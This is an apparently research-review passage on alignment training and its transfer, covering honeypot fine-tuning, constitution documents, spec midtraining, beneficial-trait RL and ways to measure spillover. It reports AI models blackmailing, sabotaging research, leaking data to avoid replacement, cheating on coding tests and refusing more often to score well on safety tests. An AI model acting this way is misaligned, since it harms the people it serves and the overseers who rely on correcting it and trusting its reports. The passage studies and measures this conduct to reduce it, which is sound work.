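Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy for misbehaviour in honeypots, which was to train on honeypots. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of new ones, and a judge model discarded the answers in which the assistant took the bait. The researchers then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens. Every transcript showed an assistant resisting a temptation very like those in the tests, yet the average misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. (The average covers three tests, on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.)

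The researchers next had Claude write new answers, using a temporary system prompt to encourage qualities such as transparency, openness about uncertainty and respect for established rules. They deleted this prompt before training so that the model would learn to answer the same way without it. In the new answers, Claude more often reasoned about ethics instead of simply passing over the bad option. Training on the best set reduced misalignment to about 3%, and enlarging the set to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. The researchers repeated some comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

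The gradient formula suggests one reason why Claude learned so little from the plain refusals. It already resisted the bait in 78% of cases, and the refusals were its own, so most of them probably had a fairly high probability before training. Answers written under a special prompt are less likely once the prompt is removed, so training on them changes the weights more. Alternatively, the ethical reasoning may narrow down which rule Claude learns, because a refusal explained in terms of honesty and human oversight fits a principle that also covers blackmail.

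A result with another prompt supports the gradient explanation. The researchers trained the model on well-behaved answers preceded by a prompt telling it to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, and they report that this lowered misalignment further. Good answers are less likely after such a prompt, so training on each one changes the model more, which is inoculation prompting in reverse. Both explanations could still be partly right. Training on answers that were equally unusual but contained no ethical reasoning would help to separate their effects.

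### Advice to people with dilemmas

A good test score is weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere if the training data nearly copies the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on honeypots did not reduce misalignment on a broader automated assessment. The training suppressed misaligned behaviour on the honeypots but did little about its underlying cause.

The researchers therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold. It asks what caused an earlier automated blackout and suggests faster approvals and looser limits for actions that are easy to reverse.

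Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well on the honeypots as training on 85 million tokens of the best honeypot data. The model trained on the advice also did better on an older version of the broader assessment. The advice chats don't look much like the tests, but both involve a conflict between a goal and a rule. A measure of distance based on wording or format would miss that similarity.

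The advice data came from a six-step pipeline based on Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave:

1. Break the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft a prompt for each scenario.
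4. Have Claude review the prompt and rewrite it, for example to remove background that a real user would leave out.
5. Generate an answer under a temporary system prompt that encourages responses in line with the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrite the answer to match it as closely as possible.

The researchers then left out single steps to see which ones mattered.

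| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment in honeypots |
|---|---|
| None of these datasets | 22% |
| Honeypots, plain refusals | 15% |
| Honeypots, best answers with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same approach, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, all six steps | about 1% |
| Advice without the prompt rewrite (step 4) | 2% |
| Advice without the answer rewrite (step 6) | 19% |

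Omitting the prompt rewrite made a difference of only 2%, which is within the margin of error. Omitting the answer rewrite removed 18 of the 21 percentage points of improvement, even though the prompts stayed the same. This is strong evidence that most of the improvement came from rewriting the answers.

It is less clear which quality of the answers mattered. The rewrite may have changed their length, clarity and consistency as well as their ethics, and the experiment removes all these changes at once. Oddly, a temporary system prompt was enough to produce good honeypot data but not good advice data. Claude's first drafts of advice may have contained less of the reasoning that carries over to its own decisions, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test this.

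### Documents about the intended character

If the reasons behind good behaviour matter, a developer could also teach them directly. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on synthetic documents about the constitution, styled as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and then on a small, general set of chats. Over 300 million tokens of documents lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A large set with more emphasis on stories about admirable AIs lowered it from 65% to 19%.

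These figures are not directly comparable with the 1% measured after training on the advice data. They come from models at a different stage of training and cover only blackmail, while the 1% is an average of three tests. The documents also took about a hundred times as many tokens as the advice. But they can describe a whole character, including its motives, whereas a chat only shows what that character said on one occasion.

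The researchers compared documents with chats by turning each document into a user's question and an assistant's answer with nearly the same content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better than those trained on the chats and made up fewer details about it. On open-ended questions about values, the documents had only a slight advantage. The researchers suggest that pretraining gets a model used to learning facts from documents, while an unfamiliar claim in a chat answer may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

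The experimental models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. This suggests they were not just reciting it, but the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved all three scores separately. The models also described Claude's beliefs differently depending on whether the question asked what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap, which fits the earlier finding that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better when the scenario called the AI Claude.

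The stories narrate a character's decisions and inner state. About 12,000 of them showed an AI setting boundaries, managing self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other honeypot misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, although many were about ordinary conversations and none focused on blackmail. The persona selection model predicts this kind of effect, because the stories change the kind of character the language model associates with AIs. The researchers do not know whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have the same effect.

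Kutasov and colleagues tested whether these gains survive later training, using four versions of a model similar in size to Claude Haiku. One had trained only on general chat and agentic data. The other three had trained first on constitution documents, and then on general data, harmlessness examples or questions about the model's values. All four then went through RL on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The advantage from the documents and good chat data lasted, and RL added to it.

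That is a fairly easy test of persistence, since the RL rewarded the same sort of behaviour as the documents. A coding task that rewards cheating would be a much harder one. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit such rewards.

### The same demonstrations after different documents

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses documents to control what a model learns from a fixed set of examples. A model spec is a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. After pretraining, the method adds a stage in which the model trains on varied synthetic documents that discuss the spec. The model is then fine-tuned on example conversations as usual.

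They demonstrated the effect with fine-tuning chats that expressed cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone with those tastes might value affordable things or American things, or might just like certain cheeses. The researchers wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats.

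The two models generalised differently. The one trained on the affordability documents favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other gave more pro-American answers to economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed the intended values less strongly, so the documents and chats both contributed. The results are averages over four training runs.

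In the Bayesian terms used earlier, the cheese chats barely distinguish between the two values:

$$\frac{P(\text{affordable}\mid\text{chats})}{P(\text{American}\mid\text{chats})}=\underbrace{\frac{P(\text{chats}\mid\text{affordable})}{P(\text{chats}\mid\text{American})}}_{\text{about }1}\times\frac{P(\text{affordable})}{P(\text{American})}$$

The last ratio compares how plausible the explanations were before the chats, and the documents change it. If the documents make affordability nine times as plausible as the other explanation, it should still be about nine times as plausible after any number of cheese chats.

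Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment. In their tests, a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and can leak data or endanger an employee to try to prevent this. Their spec explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data contained only short chats with one question and one answer.

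| Misalignment rate | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on chats with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The training in the middle row follows the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before answering. The documents made a very large difference for Qwen2.5-32B, but for Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning on reasoning alone produced most of the improvement.

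The researchers also varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same misalignment rate. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer when the examples had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. With the largest sets of examples, Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero misalignment with or without the documents, as long as the examples included reasoning. On this test, the documents mainly replaced a large number of demonstrations, and it would take a harder test to show whether they add anything more. These scaling results come from single training runs.

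The method can also be used to compare specs. Li and colleagues wrote one with five bare rules, a longer one that also explained the values behind those rules, and a third, about as long as the second, that divided the rules into many more specific ones. Both longer specs reduced misalignment, but explanations worked better than extra rules against one fault, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify causing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this fault fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with more rules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

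### Rewards for beneficial behaviour

In RL, changing the reward can change what a model learns even when the prompts stay the same. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They generated conversations to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, in 12 fields such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own grading criteria. In one, a user asks whether a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier is real, and the criteria reward a clear retraction with no new invented sources.

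The researchers trained one model on OpenAI's standard RL data and another on 95% standard data and 5% beneficial-trait conversations, using the same amount of computation. On new beneficial-trait conversations, the second model scored an average of 0.607, compared with 0.406 for the standard model. It also did better on 44 of 53 separately designed evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

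Some of these tests covered the same fields as the training conversations. The researchers therefore trained another model with only health conversations in the 5%, and tested it on 19 evaluations that had nothing to do with health. It did better on 17 of them, with 14 significant improvements and one significant decline. These are four of the scores, with higher meaning better behaviour:

| Test outside health | Standard RL | Health-only trait RL | Significant |
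|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 | Yes |
| Avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | Yes |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 | Yes |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | No (p = 0.27) |

This looks like emergent misalignment in reverse, with good behaviour in one field spreading to others, though the improvement on general misalignment could easily be due to chance. In the opposite direction, a model trained on conversations that excluded health and science still improved on health tests.

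The most informative control kept the multi-field conversations but replaced the reward with one for general helpfulness and following instructions. The resulting model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations (all corrected p-values were at least 0.75), while the model trained with the beneficial-trait reward improved significantly on seven. The reward must therefore account for much of the effect, just as the rewritten answers did in Anthropic's advice experiment.

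A model can score well on many safety tests by refusing more often. The multi-field beneficial-trait model refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the standard model, and its refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the two models only on prompts that neither refused. The multi-field model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11.

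Seven of the 20 tests in that average measure the trained traits, and their average gain is 0.20. The other 13 have an average gain of about 0.06, with almost no change on the tests of scheming (+0.002) and deception in written reasoning (−0.003). Refusals don't explain all the transfer, but some of the main results probably depend on them.

The model might also have learned to recognise tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use data from real ChatGPT-style use, so the model is less likely to recognise them as tests, and it improved on 14 of them. The average gain on those 16 was 3.6 points, compared with an implied average of about 11.5 on the other 37. The two groups also differ in subject, so the smaller gain does not prove that the model behaves better when it detects a test.

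Scores rose by 7.1 points on a software-engineering test and by 4.7 on graduate-level science questions. Gains in competition mathematics and instruction-following were not significant. The software-engineering gain is surprising because the training conversations were about honesty and caution, and the two runs may have differed by chance in ways unrelated to the reward. The error bars reflect variation between test samples, so they do not show how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training.

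Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the improvements would survive a prompt telling the model to give poor medical guidance. With that prompt, the standard model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the beneficial-trait model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt asking for careful guidance helped both models about equally, so the beneficial-trait model had not simply become less responsive to prompts in general.

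The researchers then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The beneficial-trait model's score on a main health test fell by 0.31, almost as much as the comparison model's fall of 0.35. Its score on general misalignment fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the comparison model. But the comparison model had not been through RL, and the researchers acknowledge that any long RL run might have provided the same protection, so we can't conclude from this result that the beneficial-trait reward was responsible.

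### Evidence from outside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI each tested their own models, and many of OpenAI's evaluations are internal. Kutasov and colleagues say that replication by other laboratories is still needed, and warn that details of Anthropic's training may matter in ways they have not documented.

The two companies' results partly support each other. The companies used different models and training methods, and both found that training on the same prompts transferred much better when the signal was more informative, but neither repeated the other's experiment. Outsiders can check the midtraining work more easily because it uses openly available Llama and Qwen models and its code is public, but its researchers also belong to Anthropic or its fellowship programme.

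A model's success on existing honeypots may also be weak evidence of how it will behave on new ones. In a follow-up to its research on blackmail, Anthropic reports substantial progress on the original tests but concerning behaviour in new simulated deployments. Its researchers found this behaviour by writing a wide range of new scenarios and running them with Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models.

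### Distance from the starting model

A related question is why RL often damages a model's existing abilities less than SFT does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. When SFT and RL models did equally well on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all of their performance on six unrelated tests, while the SFT models lost much more.

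The best predictor of this loss was the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task:

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the new task, $\pi_0$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\pi$ is the model after it. $D$ is large if the original model often gave answers that training has made much less likely. A curve based on $D$ explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification network and 71% in the language models. In the image network, the size of the change to the weights explained only 34% to 58%.

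Unlike SFT, RL is on-policy (it trains on the model's own current answers), and it usually also makes bad answers less likely. To separate these two effects, Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model only on its own correct answers and another on good and bad answers from external sources. The source of the answers mattered more than the use of bad ones. Training on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full RL, while training on the external answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT, even though it included bad examples.

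An invented example shows why training a model on its own answers keeps it close to its starting point. Suppose a medical model gives an overconfident answer 60% of the time, a casual admission of doubt 30% of the time and a formal one 10% of the time. Rewarding either admission removes the overconfident answer and keeps the other two in the same proportion, giving 75% casual and 25% formal. SFT on formal reference answers pushes the model towards 100% formal. Both models always admit doubt, but SFT has also changed the style of the admissions from mostly casual to formal.

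The paper proves that keeping only the successful answers in this way gives the distribution closest to the original among all those that always succeed. It measures closeness by the KL divergence with the two models swapped, which predicted forgetting almost as well. In the example, this divergence is $\log 2.5 \approx 0.92$ for the rewarded mixture and $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ for formal answers only. The proof for full RL needs further assumptions about which distributions the model can represent.

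SFT can also keep a model close to the original if the reference answers are close to the original model's outputs. In the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct labels closest to the original model's outputs, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers generated by an RL-trained model did about as well as RL.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* found a similar pattern in a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, fine-tuned only on mathematics. SFT used solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model, with or without a long reasoning trace, and RL rewarded correct final answers.

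| Model | Mathematics, average | Tests without much reasoning, average | KL on mathematics | KL on instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 45.7 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT, short solutions | 32.3 | 29.0 | 0.372 | 0.283 |
| SFT, long reasoning | 49.8 | 21.1 | not given | not given |
| RL | 53.8 | 53.2 | 0.084 | 0.019 |

When asked to write a resignation email, the SFT model trained on long reasoning filled its answer with words such as "wait" and "alternatively", a habit from working through mathematics problems that was no use in this task. In its answer, 158 tokens had changed rank from the original model's ranking, compared with 14 for the RL model.

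KL divergence does not fully explain forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found smaller divergence and less forgetting with RL, but the correlation between the two across models, methods and datasets was only 0.52. When it compared SFT on a model's own answers with ordinary SFT, a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

Staying close to the starting model should help preserve good dispositions that the new training does not cover, such as refusing dangerous requests, but it could also preserve bad ones. If a model starts with a tendency to blackmail in agentic scenarios, conservative RL on ordinary chats may leave much of that tendency in place. This may be why it helps to train on constitution documents before RL, since they improve the starting point that RL then tends to preserve.

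Anthropic's results with plain honeypot refusals fit this pattern. The refusals were the model's own acceptable answers, much like the successful answers in the medical example, and training on them changed its behaviour only a little. The rewritten advice differed more from what the model would have said unaided, and it transferred far better. A developer who wants a new disposition to spread may therefore need to change the model more than one who only wants to add a skill without damage.

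Even so, an important change in behaviour can produce only a small average divergence. Suppose training raises the chance of a refusal from 10% to 60%, the first token decides whether the model refuses, and nothing else changes. The divergence on that token is about 0.55, which averages to about 0.001 per token over a 500-token answer, far below any of the KL figures in the table. OpenAI's beneficial-trait training could therefore have changed many dispositions without moving the model far by this measure.

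## Measuring transfer and predicting it before training

A small average divergence can hide a large change in behaviour, so a developer has to test the model directly on unfamiliar prompts to find out how far a disposition has spread. The results are easy to misread because drift, a change in answer length or a judge's mistakes can look like transfer.

### Controls for a transfer test

A sound test compares at least three models: the original, the one trained on the disposition, and a copy of the original trained on neutral data. Suppose the developer of the medical model tests all three on four kinds of prompt and measures how often each admits doubt when it is wrong, with these invented results.

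| Model | New medical questions | Legal questions | Code | Invoice task with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10% | 12% | 8% | 3% |
| Fine-tuned on neutral medical chats | 14% | 20% | 9% | 2% |
| Fine-tuned to admit doubt | 70% | 42% | 21% | 5% |

The rate on legal questions rose by 30 points, but neutral training alone raised it by 8. With the neutral model as the baseline, the transfer ratio for law is 22/56, or 0.39, instead of 0.5. The ratio is 0.21 for code and 0.05 for the invoice task. A developer who tested only legal questions would not see that the behaviour nearly disappears when the model uses tools.

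The neutral data should resemble the real training data in everything except the disposition, including who wrote the answers. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary answers from three other models. Llama's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers when that model was Qwen3-8B (correlation 0.90) or GPT-4.1-mini (0.71). For Nemotron-120B, the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance. So if another model writes the answers that admit doubt, it should also write the neutral ones.

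Fine-tuning on harmless data can also lead to answers that are judged misaligned. *Position* (2026) fine-tuned models on two sets of harmless but unusual preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological, and asked the eight standard questions about emergent misalignment 150 times each. The judge rated 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent answers as misaligned, respectively. Kaczér and colleagues had found a similar rate of 4.0% after training on insecure code. A rate of about 5% therefore means little without a matched control. The number of discarded answers also matters, because only 918 of the aesthetic model's 1,200 answers were coherent enough to count.

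Ceiling effects can hide transfer. If the original model already expresses doubt in its answers to 96% of legal questions, training can raise that rate by only 4 percentage points, however strong its effect. Harder test prompts, on which the original model shows the behaviour less often, leave more room for change. Log-odds also help because they give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. They cannot show a change, though, if every answer already gets the top score.

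Judge errors distort rates in a more predictable way. If $p$ is the true rate, $m$ is the share of real cases the judge misses, and $f$ is the share of other answers it wrongly counts, the measured rate is

$$q=(1-m)\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

Every measured difference between two models then shrinks by the factor $1-m-f$. With $m$ at 10% and $f$ at 5%, a true rise of 60 points looks like 51 and a rise of 30 looks like 25.5. The true and measured figures both give a transfer ratio of 0.5, because the factor cancels. If the judge is worse on one kind of prompt, however, the measured ratio will be wrong. For example, if the judge missed 40% of the admissions of doubt in code comments, a true ratio of 0.5 for code would appear as 0.32. People should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions for each kind of prompt.

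*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently, and that a low overall rate could hide large shifts in individual behaviours. It also warns that lost capability can be mistaken for a change in behaviour when only a single rate is used. A capability test alongside the main one helps to tell the two apart.

A further safeguard is to run the test on a model known to have the behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did this by giving its misalignment tests to models with emergent misalignment. Their scores rose substantially, which showed that the tests could detect misalignment.

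### Why one unfamiliar test set is not enough

Developers often use one unfamiliar test set to represent all the others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) examined this practice on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned models from the OPT, OLMo2 and SmolLM families on either SNLI or MNLI and tested them on seven other datasets throughout training.

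Scores on two unfamiliar test sets will usually rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this shared improvement, the researchers fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts accuracy on test set $d$ from accuracy on the trained kind of example. They then calculated how far each checkpoint $t$ was from the prediction, and correlated these differences between test sets:

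$$e^d_t=s^d_t-f^d(s^{\text{in}}_t),\qquad \rho_{d_1,d_2}=\operatorname{corr}(e^{d_1},e^{d_2})$$

Here $s^d_t$ is the accuracy on the unfamiliar set and $s^{\text{in}}_t$ is the accuracy on prompts of the trained kind. Suppose the curves predict 70% and 60% on two test sets at some checkpoint, and the model scores 74% and 63%, better than expected on both. If that keeps happening, the partial correlation is positive, and accuracy on one set helps predict accuracy on the other.

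Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the correlations between test sets, which can be positive for one model and negative for another. After training on MNLI, the partial correlation between RTE and PAWS was −0.99 for OLMo2 7B, 0.29 for OLMo2 32B and 0.63 for OPT 2.7B. ANLI and PAWS had a positive correlation in all eight models trained on MNLI, but a slightly negative one in two of the eight trained on SNLI.

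The raw scores show that a model can transfer well to one dataset and perform near chance on another. OPT 30B, trained on SNLI, reached 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would give 50%. SmolLM had higher partial correlations on average than the older OPT model of similar size, so newer models may generalise more evenly. However, some of its pairs still had correlations around −0.6.

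These experiments concern a capability, and the main ones used only 128 training examples. Checkpoints from the same run also resemble one another, so some of the extreme correlations may be due to chance. Still, there is no reason to assume that dispositions transfer more uniformly. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, for example, the models' confidence stayed calibrated on new subjects but not in a new format.

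### Answer length and label balance

A model can also improve on an unfamiliar test because of an incidental feature of its training data. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B separately on nine datasets for mathematics, coding, sentence comparison, sentiment and toxicity, then tested each model on ten tasks.

Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 9.8% to 19.2% after training on code, but only to 13.4% after training on Goat, a set of arithmetic problems. Goat's answers are much shorter than GSM8K's, while those in the coding data are closer in length. Krishna and colleagues suggest that length explains part of the difference in accuracy. They did not vary answer length while keeping the content fixed, so this explanation remains uncertain.

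The evidence on label balance is stronger because the researchers changed the balance directly. The original Flipkart dataset of customer reviews was 81% positive. They made a second version in which half of the reviews were negative and compared models trained on each.

| Training data | Film reviews (IMDB) | Toxicity (Pile) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 38.5% |
| Flipkart, original balance | 77.2% | 39.1% |
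| Flipkart, half negative | 57.8% | 50.1% |

The same change reduced transfer to film reviews but increased transfer to toxicity detection. Models trained on either version tended to label film reviews as negative, especially those trained on the balanced version. This may be because they learned to treat long reviews as negative, since Flipkart's negative reviews are longer than its positive ones.

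Overall similarity between datasets predicted transfer poorly. A dataset of sentence comparisons closely resembled the mathematics training data in style and meaning, but training on it did not improve accuracy on GSM8K. Training on the Flipkart reviews, which were very different in style, raised GSM8K accuracy to 14.6%.

The researchers also trained a model on Amazon reviews with deliberately wrong labels. On three other tasks, it did about as well as a model trained on correct labels. But both scored lower than the original model did in the main experiment, so the comparison shows that wrong labels did little extra harm, not that they taught the model anything useful.

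Answer length could also mislead a test of dispositions. A model that writes longer answers has more chances to use a phrase like "I may be wrong", so it could admit doubt more often without any change in how it treats uncertainty. The neutral training set should match the others in answer length and in the proportion of questions the model can answer.

### A matrix of 24 dispositions

To measure spillover, Hunter and colleagues raised each of their 24 traits using up to four methods: a system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, SFT on 50 example answers, and RL with a judge's score as the reward. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. For each model and method, the results form a matrix with a row for each trait raised and a column for each trait measured.

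Spillover from trait $A$ to trait $B$ is the score for $B$ after raising $A$, minus its score in the original model:

$$S_{M,E}(A\to B)=z_B\big(E(M,A)\big)-z_B(M)$$

$M$ is the model, $E$ is the method, and $E(M,A)$ is the model after the method has raised $A$. The score comes from a judge's rating $s$, between 0 and 100, of each answer to the set of test prompts $P_B$:

$$z_B(X)=\frac{1}{\sigma_B}\cdot\frac{1}{|P_B|}\sum_{p\in P_B}\log\frac{s_B(X,p)+0.5}{100.5-s_B(X,p)}$$

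The logarithm turns each rating into log-odds, with 0.5 added so that ratings of 0 and 100 give finite values. A rise from 90 to 99 then counts almost as much as a rise from 50 to 90. Dividing by $\sigma_B$, the standard deviation of these values for trait $B$, makes different traits comparable, so a spillover of 1 is a shift of one standard deviation.

The median ratio of off-target to on-target change was 0.27 overall and between 0.20 and 0.31 across methods and kinds of model. Some of the 0.27 may be noise, because the ratio ignores the direction of change, so random variation between runs increases it.

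SFT on cooperative answers raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 0.84. It also raised punitiveness by 0.62 and lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each. Training a model to claim sentience had a larger side effect, raising self-preservation by 1.10.

Each trait in the matrix has its own test prompts, so moving from one column to another changes both the trait and the prompts. The matrix therefore does not show how a trait weakens as prompts grow less familiar. If training on honesty barely affects risk-taking, the traits may be unrelated, or the risk-taking prompts may be too different from the training prompts. Measuring honesty on the risk-taking prompts would help tell these explanations apart.

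There are other reasons for caution about individual cells. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination once, and some of the traits are closely related. One model, GPT-5.6-luna, judged all the answers. When a second judge scored 1,200 of them, the two judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 overall and between 0.69 and 0.95 for individual traits. However, people only spot-checked the ratings.

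### Drift towards the base model

Hunter and colleagues measure a trait's drift as the average spillover onto it from raising each of the other traits. Under SFT, Qwen3.5-9B drifted towards claiming sentience (+0.72), complying with harmful requests (+0.56) and caring less about the user (−0.99).

These shifts resemble a partial return to the base model, the model before its assistant training. Across the 24 traits, drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the assistant. A general pull towards the middle of the scale could explain some of this, but the correlation was still 0.72 after the researchers controlled for each trait's starting level. One interpretation is that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of the habits that post-training taught. This would weaken habits the model already had, unlike reversion on prompts that safety training never reached.

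In the control models trained on neutral data, the shifts correlated with drift at 0.46 but were smaller. In Qwen3.5-9B, compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.15 and care for the user fell by 0.34. Neutral training therefore reproduces only part of the drift. The rest may come from features that the trait datasets share, such as strong opinions, so a developer who relies on very bland control data could underestimate drift.

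Drift also makes the cooperation result less surprising. The 0.84 rise in compliance is an average over three models, and drift alone raised compliance by 0.56 in one of them. The 0.52 fall in care for the user is smaller than Qwen3.5-9B's average drift. Cooperation training may still have its own effect, but these figures do not separate it from drift.

### Which signals predict spillover

Hunter and colleagues tested several ways to predict the SFT matrix. They compared predictions with results using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and actual orders of the effects match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

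| Predictor | Training it requires | Correlation with SFT spillover |
|---|---|---|
| The same SFT on the other two models | SFT on other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt that asks for the trait | None | 0.58 |
| Average drift | SFT on other traits | 0.58 |
| RL on the same trait | RL | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts | None | about 0.35 |
| Training on nothing in particular | SFT on neutral data | 0.34 |
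| Correlations between traits in people | None | 0.32 |
| The model's forecasts about itself | None | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, of $B$ on $A$ | SFT on the other trait | 0.18 |

Repeating the training on other models predicted transfer best, with a score of 0.71, but some of that score probably reflects drift that all three models share. Predicting from drift alone gives 0.58 without any information about the target trait. To see what is special about a new dataset, a developer should subtract average drift from both the prediction and the result before comparing them.

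A system prompt works nearly as well and requires no training. The developer tells the model to show the trait and observes what else changes. The effects of RL predicted those of SFT less well, even for the same model and trait, so measurements from one training method may not apply to the other.

Claude Opus 5.5 made its forecasts from the test definitions, without seeing any results. It did about as well when told to use its intuition as when given the best theory the researchers supplied. It predicted the direction of spillover correctly 64% of the time, compared with 60% for the models' predictions about themselves.

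Few-shot prompting predicted SFT spillover much better in the Qwen base model (a correlation of 0.67) than in the assistant version of the same model (0.16), where eight examples often failed to raise even the target trait. In the political experiments of Graham and colleagues, prompting with five examples also understated how far fine-tuning would shift views on other subjects. Few-shot prompting can suggest the direction of a change, but it is a poor guide to its size, and fine-tuning may cause a change even when prompting does not.

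Forecasts can also have a high rank correlation with the actual effects and still get their sizes wrong. The forecasts based on human psychology ranked effects moderately well, but when they predicted a sizeable effect, the actual effect was typically only 0.63 times the predicted size.

The direction and size of side effects can also depend on different factors. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) built a matrix of 67 behaviours using steering vectors instead of fine-tuning. The size of the side effects depended mainly on the target behaviour, while the model's internal representations before steering helped to predict their direction. The same signals may not work for fine-tuning, but the result is a reason to forecast direction and size separately.

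### Predicting one topic from another

Predictions can be more precise when a developer has already trained similar models and measured the same trait on the same topics. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the rate of unsafe or sycophantic answers on a new topic follows the rate on the trained topic along a nearly straight line, once both are on a probit scale:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

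The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With an invented intercept $\alpha$ of −0.5 and slope $\beta$ of 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 80% of medical questions should give them to about 50% of DIY questions. If the medical rate were 50%, the DIY rate should be about 31%.

The researchers fitted lines to results from five models with different training settings, then predicted each model's results from a line fitted to the other four. These predictions explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. Some models were exceptions. For transfer from extreme sports to medicine, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others.

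These results are compatible with those of Boglioni and colleagues, who removed the part of performance that depends on the kind of example used in training. Performance on familiar prompts can predict much of the performance on unfamiliar ones, while the rest varies unpredictably between test sets.

Each line applies only to one pair of topics and one way of training. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line, but training only some of the layers could change its slope. From medical to DIY advice, training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, while training only the last three gave 0.37. The method also requires the trained model's rate on the topic it was trained on, so it can reduce the amount of testing but cannot predict transfer before training.

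### Forecasts from the training data

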